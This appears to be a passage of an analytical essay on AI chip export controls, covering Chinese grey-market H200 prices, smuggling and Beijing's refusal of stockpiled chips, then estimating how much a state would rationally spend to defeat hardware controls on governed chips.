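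With the American charge, a $30,000 H200 would cost a Chinese buyer $37,500. The university paid roughly 75% more than that. The server price per chip is even higher, partly because it includes the rest of the server. EconoTimes also points out that the server price is a quote, and nobody has confirmed a sale at that level.

The price of an H200 server tripled during a year when the United States relaxed its ban on the chip, so American controls can't fully explain the increase. Demand for compute grew quickly, and Beijing's limits kept most of the legal supply out of the country. Bringing a US-licensed H200 to the mainland through an intermediary without a Chinese permit evades only China's controls.

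Blackwell chips are different because the United States never lifted its ban on selling them to China. Smugglers meet some of the demand. The estimate cited earlier, of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, comes to over 18,000 a month. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests how large a single smuggling channel could be. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion of purchases from Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $50,000 each, that would be 240,000 chips. It is unknown how many of them, if any, reached China.

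According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so the chips don't have to enter China. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that controls on physical exports didn't apply to this kind of access, and the House passed his bill to extend the controls to cover it. The November rule did much of the same by regulation. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's full effect would not appear until February 2027.

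### Why Beijing left the chips in Hong Kong

To a government that believed in the race, the stockpile would have been worth far more than the $22.5 billion it would cost, including the American charge. In the same contest, with China's 1 million chips against 5 million, another 600,000 would raise China's chance of winning from 17% to 24% at r = 1. With a $10 trillion prize, that increase is worth $758 billion. At r = 4, China's chance would rise from 0.2% to 1%, which is worth $88 billion.

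Beijing's refusal implies that it didn't value compute infinitely, unless officials thought importing the chips would hurt China's chances in some other way. Beijing could have valued compute very highly and still refused the chips, since it had several reasons to keep them out.

#### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

The *Financial Times* reported that Beijing wanted the chips kept offshore to help domestic chipmakers, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* ("China Reportedly Approves Nvidia H200 Imports, with 10,000 Each for ByteDance and Tencent"). The permits fit this explanation well, because officials allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve running models for Chinese processors. They were also willing to let companies use H200s in Hong Kong.

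Suppose Beijing thought that keeping out the stockpile of 600,000 chips was worth $100 billion to its chip industry, about as much as the national chip fund has raised. Suppose it also thought that without a race the chips would be worth only their price. At r = 1, it would have refused them only if it put q below about 14%. At r = 4, it would have refused them even if it was certain that the race would have one winner, because China is so far behind that the chips would hardly help. The refusal is therefore evidence against a high q only if Beijing thinks that a country with much less compute has a fair chance of winning.

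Whether Beijing accepts imported chips also depends on how soon it expects the race to end. Suppose China makes 750,000 chips in the first year. If it imports another 600,000 every year, its own production grows by 20% a year, but if it imports none, domestic companies have more customers and production grows by 40%. Without imports, China would add fewer chips in each of the first three years and have a smaller total through the fifth. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would therefore take the imports, while one that expected a decade-long contest might refuse them in order to win.

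Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price, which is more than the whole Hong Kong stockpile would cost. This fits less well with the explanation that Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers, because if it lets the cards in, which it may not, it will give Nvidia a large part of the market anyway.

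#### Dependence and remote control

Beijing's questions about the H20 show that it takes hidden controls seriously, or at least finds it useful to appear to. The H200 gave it more reason to worry, because every chip had to pass through the United States for testing on its way to China, though there is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the chips.

The risk of a remote shutdown would not by itself make the chips a bad purchase. By the earlier estimate of its earnings, a chip is worth about $117,000, with nearly half of that coming in the first year. With a 20% chance of permanent shutdown at the start of each later year, it would still be worth about $97,000, or 17% less. Chinese buyers were paying far more than 17% above the official price.

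A hostile power would probably use an off-switch in its chips during a war or a blockade, when the compute mattered most, and it could disable every chip at once. That risk is a good reason to keep foreign chips out of the armed forces and the power grid, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a company that makes video apps, such as ByteDance, which Beijing did let have 10,000.

The supply proved unreliable, as Nvidia stopped shipping within about three months of the first sizeable deliveries. An official who had warned against depending on American chips could cite the halt as proof without finding any hidden controls.

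#### Bargaining

The H200 licences came out of trade negotiations, and Trump and Xi met again in September and November 2026. Beijing may have refused the chips hoping for a better offer, such as permission to buy Blackwells. The Chinese government lost little directly by holding out. If most of the stockpile was unsold, Nvidia and its distributors bore the loss in value as the chips aged, though Chinese companies also went without them.

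Beijing let in the first large deliveries a few weeks before the September summit, which could have been a gesture of goodwill or a response to companies desperate for chips. If Beijing was holding out for better terms, it had failed by November, when Washington made its rules stricter. A buyer can bargain hard over something it values highly, but only if it thinks it can wait, so the bargaining explanation also suggests that Beijing didn't expect the race to end soon.

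#### Rented compute abroad

Chinese companies that could rent Blackwells in Malaysia had less need for older chips in Hong Kong. Beijing could then protect its chipmakers without cutting its AI companies off from good hardware.

The prices suggest renting met only part of the demand. The $117,000 value of a newer GB200 is based on American rents. A company that could rent as many GB200s as it wanted on those terms would pay about the same overall as one that bought H200s at $112,000 each and ran them itself, and it would get a much faster chip. Some buyers may have wanted the hardware in China for security or legal reasons, but others probably couldn't rent enough.

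The November rule tests whether rented compute was the main reason Beijing could refuse the stockpiled chips. If it was, Beijing should become more willing to admit them as foreign data centres lose the right to serve Chinese customers. If Beijing keeps refusing, protection or fear of dependence is the more likely reason.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers accounts for more of Beijing's decisions than the other explanations do, including which uses it allowed and why it sent companies to Hong Kong. But Beijing also issued permits for training, the use Washington most wanted to prevent. It evidently puts some value on frontier training, though not enough to admit 600,000 chips at once.

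### From companies' prices to a state's valuation

Prices on the unofficial market show what companies will pay. The university's purchase implies that an H200 on the mainland was worth at least $65,000 to that buyer, and some companies would probably have paid more. That price was about $28,000 above the official one, and the difference roughly measures the value of getting one more chip past both governments' controls.

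Multiplying $28,000 by the 600,000 stockpiled chips gives $17 billion, but that many chips would push the price down. If the price fell steadily to the official level as they arrived, the gain would be about half as much, or $8 billion. Beijing gave up roughly that much in commercial benefits by refusing the chips, unless companies found others.

A state values compute for the same commercial benefits as companies do, but it can also value it for much more. ByteDance, like the American companies, has no reason to pay extra for a benefit to the whole country, such as a lower chance of American domination, but the Chinese government does if it believes the danger is real. The price companies will pay is therefore a lower bound on what the compute is worth to a state that cares about both their profits and its own security.

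The bound is rough because a state can value a particular chip less than its companies do. Beijing, for example, has counted the harm to Huawei and the danger of depending on foreign chips against the H200. Those objections apply to foreign chips, not to compute in general. They would be weaker for a secret project that needed a large cluster quickly, and weaker still for foreign chips that were already in China and its engineers had learned to control.

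A market price also contains almost no information about how much more a state would pay for chips because of the race. In the earlier example, Beijing would pay either $2 billion or $40 billion above a batch's commercial value, depending only on how likely its leaders thought American domination was. Companies would pay the same price in both cases.

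## How chip designers estimate a state's attack budget

The prices that Chinese companies pay for restricted chips give a rough minimum for what compute is worth to the state. But someone designing a governed chip needs to know the maximum an actor would rationally spend on defeating the controls, called the attack budget. Security researchers have published several threat models, which describe the attackers a design must withstand. Most specify the attacker's skill, staff or hostility. Two each give a budget of $1 billion, but neither derives it from what the attacker would gain.

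### What the published threat models assume

CNAS distinguishes three settings for governed chips: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It counts anyone who tries to get around the controls as an adversary, including a company that only wants to escape a regulation. Where inspectors can check the hardware occasionally, CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, on which interference leaves permanent marks, could be enough. Fully tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for inspections.

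Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate how many people an attacker would use. They distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who no longer care about being caught. A company evading its own government's rules could trust only a few employees, because any of them might report it. Dozens of people took part in the Volkswagen emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases. A state might use hundreds of specialists to break a treaty secretly, or thousands to break it openly.

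These numbers imply budgets, which Petrie and Aarne don't calculate. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including equipment, then over three years a covert team of 300 would cost $225 million and an overt team of 3,000 would cost $2.25 billion.

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies want to avoid licence fees or reporting requirements and would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-resourced groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States with specialised semiconductor laboratories could do much more, but Ansari considers it "economically implausible even for highly capable actors" to attack thousands of chips one at a time. That judgement depends on what a chip is worth to the attacker, which Ansari doesn't estimate. Spending $50,000 to unlock a chip is worthwhile for a state that values the chip at $1 million, but not for one that values it at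 $40,000.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a secret $1 billion project by a non-state group to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The paper also considers a state that attacks openly, may have helped to design or make the chips, and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography, but it gives no budget for this richer attacker. For 10,000 chips, $1 billion comes to $100,000 each, which is close to what a new AI chip might earn commercially. For 100,000 chips, it comes to $10,000 each, much less than they would be worth even to someone who didn't believe in a race.

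The other $1 billion comes from research on theft. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of attacker who might steal a finished AI model, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research ideas. The lowest level is one person working for a few days with up to $1,000. The fourth is 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth is 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion, and even the leading states give only a handful of operations that much priority.

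| Threat model | Strongest attacker | Budget | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Openly adversarial owner | Settings defined by hostility, not money | Escaping export controls or other rules |
| RAND | State's top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Stealing a model |
| Petrie and colleagues | "Highly-motivated" state | None given | Rivalry over AI |
| Petrie and Aarne | State openly breaking a treaty | None given, but thousands of experts | Escaping the treaty's limits |
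| O'Gara and colleagues | Well-resourced attacker, possibly a state | None given | The potential power of large AI models |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | State attacking openly | $1 billion for a non-state group, none for a state | None given |
| Ansari | State with specialised laboratories | None given | Avoiding costs and reporting (companies only) |

Two of these models connect the attacker's motive to beliefs about AI. Petrie and colleagues describe how a state might use AI to speed up AI research and gain a massive lead, which could provoke its rivals into military action. O'Gara and colleagues expect the potential power of large AI models to give some actors a strong incentive to evade controls. Neither group estimates how much spending the motive would justify.

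### How far RAND's figure applies to chips

RAND's top budget is about $250,000 per person per year if the operation lasts four years. The fourth level has only $100,000 per person per year, which is very little for skilled staff and their equipment. These figures make more sense if the state already has most of what it needs. RAND points out that such attackers develop tools and access over many years and reuse them, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. The $1 billion at the top level is in addition to infrastructure that took decades to build.

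A thief needs to get a model out only once, which may require compromising just one device, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A state that wants to train a model on locked chips has to unlock thousands of them, so the same $1 billion achieves much less if each chip needs separate work.

RAND's levels describe the operations that states can mount. They were not meant to show the most a state would pay for compute, which depends on how valuable the compute is.

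### Two limits on the budget

Suppose a state already holds a number of governed chips that it can't use without a foreign licence. It cannot rationally spend more on unlocking them than they would be worth to it unlocked. Nor should it spend more than the same computing would cost from the cheapest substitute. So

attack budget = number of chips × the smaller of (value per chip) and (cost of a substitute per chip)

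The value per chip is the state's willingness to pay for the whole batch, W, divided by the number of chips, so it reflects everything the state believes about the race. The cost of a substitute depends mainly on what is for sale. If a state can buy as many chips as it wants for $50,000 each, it shouldn't spend more than $50,000 per chip on an attack, whether it values each chip at $60,000 or $60 million.

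The main substitutes are legal purchases, rented data centres, smuggled chips and domestically made chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also mentions stockpiles of older chips without built-in controls, and secret factories that make chips without them. Each can be unsuitable for a particular buyer. For example, a secret weapons project can hardly rent from a foreign company.

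The value per chip may also be smaller than it seems, because an attacker gains only the uses that the controls blocked. Licences that forbid all use give a motive to attack both to a government that sees AI as a normal technology and to one that believes it is in an AI race. But if a chip allows ordinary commercial work and blocks only very large training runs, its owner already has most of the commercial value. The first government would then have little reason to attack, while the second would have nearly as much reason as under a full ban.

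### One-off costs and costs per chip

According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), an attacker's gain in ordinary cybercrime is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to use it.

Governed chips add a cost for each chip, because the attacker may have to do some work on every one:

gain = number of chips × (value per chip − cost per chip) − one-off cost

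Suppose an attack costs $1 billion once, for research and equipment, plus $5,000 per chip. Each chip is worth $40,000 commercially, slightly more than the official price of an H200 in China, and $1 million to a state that believes there is a race. These figures are invented, but the comparison with the H200's price is real.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the attack | $1.05 billion | $1.5 billion |
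| Cost for each chip unlocked | $105,000 | $15,000 |
| Value at $40,000 per chip | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Value at $1 million per chip | $10 billion | $100 billion |

With 100,000 chips, the attack would leave the state $2.5 billion better off on commercial values alone, without assuming an AI race. With 10,000 chips, the state would lose $650 million. The attack breaks even at about 28,600 chips.

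If each chip is worth $1 million to the state, even the smaller attack is worth nearly $9 billion more than it costs, and it would break even at about 1,000 chips. But the state would still be foolish to attack if it could buy 10,000 equivalent chips for $100,000 each, because the chips would cost $1 billion and the attack $1.05 billion. Buying is cheaper whenever the price is below $105,000 per chip. The two H200 prices reported in China in October 2026, $65,000 for a single card and $112,000 for a chip in a server, fall on either side of that threshold.

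For 100,000 chips, the dividing line drops to $15,000, which is below the price of any comparable chip. A cheap substitute therefore protects small batches of governed chips much better than large ones.

The example also suggests that a designer should try to raise the attacker's cost per chip rather than the one-off cost. To deter the commercial attack by raising the one-off cost, the designer would have to push it above $3.5 billion for 100,000 chips and above $35 billion for a million. A cost of $40,000 per chip would deter the same attacker regardless of the number of chips.

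*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes this second approach, proposing thousands of small, independent security circuits on each chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The paper also recommends issuing licences for each batch of chips under a different key, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. A flaw shared by all the circuits would undo much of this protection, so the paper suggests mixing several designs on one chip.

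### When substitutes stop limiting the budget

The substitute limit is weaker if the state can't get as much computing elsewhere as it wants. Suppose the state wants the equivalent of 10,000 chips, values each at $1 million, and can buy substitutes for $100,000 each. If the supply is unlimited, unlocking its own chips saves at most $1 billion. If only 4,000 substitutes are available, unlocking the chips saves $400 million on those and provides another 6,000 chips worth $6 billion, so the attack budget rises to $6.4 billion.

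Now suppose the state has already bought every substitute it can find and would still value another 10,000 chips at $1 million each. The unlocked chips would add to what it already had without replacing anything, so its attack budget would be the full $10 billion.

A government that believes it is in an AI race is likely to exhaust the cheaper ways of getting chips. If it values a chip at $1 million, it should buy, rent or smuggle every chip it can get for less before attempting expensive laboratory attacks. Its purchases would also raise the price of the remaining chips. Substitutes therefore restrain a government with modest ambitions quite well, but they give much less protection against a government that believes it is in a race, which is the kind that worries designers most.

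A substitute also limits a state's attack budget less if it arrives late. Suppose a state could make an equivalent chip at home for $30,000, but the chip would arrive a year later than an unlocked one. If its leaders think there is a 10% chance that the race will end during that year, waiting has an expected cost of $100,000 per chip. This raises the total cost of the homemade chip to $130,000, which makes the attack on 10,000 chips cheaper again.

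Over a longer period, domestic production could make attacks on foreign chips unnecessary. Ansari finds that assessments of China's chip industry range from generations behind recent Western designs to nearly level with them. Petrie and Aarne estimated that, once a manufacturer starts work, new chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace uncontrolled chips in frontier development. By then China might have a good substitute, which would shrink its attack budget, but only because the controls would no longer deny it much computing power.

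### Detection, retaliation and delay

An attack can fail, take too long or provoke a response. Leaving substitutes aside, a state would compare the costs and benefits roughly like this:

expected gain = chance of success × share of value left × total value − cost of the attack − chance of detection × cost of retaliation

The share of value left accounts for how late an attack succeeds. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. If an attack on the older chips succeeded two years into that period, 26% to 49% of it would remain. The chips would still have commercial uses afterwards, and what the state had learned might help it attack the next generation.

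If the earlier attack on 100,000 chips worth $40,000 each has a 60% chance of success, and the chips lose half their value before it succeeds, its expected benefit falls from $4 billion to $1.2 billion. That is less than the $1.5 billion cost, so the attack is no longer worthwhile, even if nobody ever notices it.

With the same allowances, 10,000 chips worth $1 million each bring an expected benefit of $3 billion at a cost of $1.05 billion. If there is also a 40% chance that the rival finds out and responds with sanctions that cost the state $5 billion, the expected cost rises by $2 billion, and the state expects to lose $50 million. For 100,000 chips of the same value, the expected benefit is $30 billion, so the threat of $5 billion in sanctions hardly matters.

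Tamper-evident chips rely almost entirely on this last part of the calculation. They make an attack more likely to be noticed, but not much harder. Tamper evidence, the standard Ansari recommends for states, therefore deters only attackers who mind the consequences of being caught.

The threat of punishment may not deter a government that expects the AI race to have one winner. Retaliation usually takes time, and the government may believe that once it has won, nobody will be able to punish it. If it loses, sanctions will seem minor compared with domination by a rival. A country that already faces an export ban also has less to fear from the threat of another. Petrie and colleagues want chips that can enforce rules automatically, in part because powerful states can resist punishment.

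This reasoning is reckless if no one wins the race, because the state would then face lasting sanctions. It also doesn't justify ignoring detection. Evidence of tampering can be useful even when it doesn't deter an attack, because a rival that discovers the attack early could buy more compute, repair the flaw in chips it hasn't yet shipped, or sabotage the state's data centres.

Delay matters more to such a government. If it thinks the race has a 30% chance of ending each year, a two-year attack has a 51% chance of coming too late. The government has good reason to pay for speed, but a project that can't finish in time is worth little to it, however much it values winning.

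### Should designers assume an unlimited budget?

A designer who finds these estimates too uncertain to use might assume that a state can spend whatever it needs. Petrie and colleagues come close to this assumption when they ask for enclosures that resist highly motivated states without saying how much those states could spend.

There is a reasonable case for the assumption. In the race models, 100,000 chips can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to a state that is level with its rival, so an estimate of $1 billion could be far too low. Governments could also easily afford $1 billion. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Even North Korea could pay for a $1 billion attack in less than three years if it gave up its other cyber operations.

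A designer who relied on publicly known attacks would probably underestimate the attacker. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed more about what leading states can do than about what criminals and amateurs can do.

A state usually runs out of other resources before it runs out of money. For its top level, RAND assumes people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and a government can't hire many of those at short notice. Petrie and Aarne list other limits on attacks that need work on each chip, including the supply of equipment, the time each chip takes and the share of attempts that succeed.

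If unlocking one chip occupied a specialised machine for a whole day, a laboratory with ten machines would unlock 3,650 chips a year and take about 27 years to unlock 100,000. Finishing in a year would require 274 machines and enough trained people to run them day and night. If the work ruined one chip in five, the state would end up with 80,000 working chips. More money would help, but only as fast as suppliers could deliver the machines and the state could train the staff.

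Secrecy limits how many people can work on a project. If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance of exposure over three years is about 9% for a team of 30 and 59% for a team of 300. For a team of 3,000, exposure is almost certain. A state therefore can't simply add staff until the problem is solved unless it has stopped hiding the project, in which case time and skill are the main constraints.

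I find the reply convincing for attacks that need work on each chip.

<br>

It is much weaker against a single flaw that unlocks every chip of a design, because using such a flaw may take few people and little equipment. Ansari considers the most serious threat from states to be a weakness inserted during design or manufacture that spreads through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne add that states bound by a treaty may help design the chips used to enforce it, which would give them an opportunity to insert such a weakness.

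An attacker may target the people who issue licences instead of the chips. At the workshop behind the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, twenty experts rated spies and careless or disloyal staff as the greatest threat to AI companies' research secrets. A licensing office could have the same weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends that several independent parties approve each use of the licensing keys, so that no single person or office can give them away. Assuming that the attacker has an unlimited budget is little help against these threats, because the attack might be cheap.

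AI could also make skill less scarce. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who weighs the cost of an attack against the value of the target and the chance of success. It predicts that AI will give attackers a better chance for each dollar they spend, and that defenders will benefit more slowly. Physical attacks on chips may be harder to automate than the software attacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can already carry out. But designers can't change a chip's circuits after selling it, so they have to estimate how skilled attackers will be several years later, when AI will probably be much better.

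Commercial designers have a rule of thumb for how much protection to add. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scaling Anti-Tamper Protection To Meet Escalating Threats*, which promotes the chip security company Rambus's services, advises them to identify the opponent and add at least one countermeasure beyond the opponent's "skill or budget". Against a criminal group, that could mean building for an attacker one RAND level higher. RAND has no level above a leading state's top-priority operation, so the rule doesn't help with the hardest case.

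The defender's budget is also limited. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept controls that added 1 to 2% to their costs in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. For a $5 billion cluster of 100,000 chips, that is $50 million to $1 billion. A designer who expects the attacker to run short of time and equipment should spend most of this on making each chip slow to unlock. A designer more worried about a single flaw shared across chips should spend it on varied designs, outside audits and, as CNAS recommends, public prizes for finding weaknesses.
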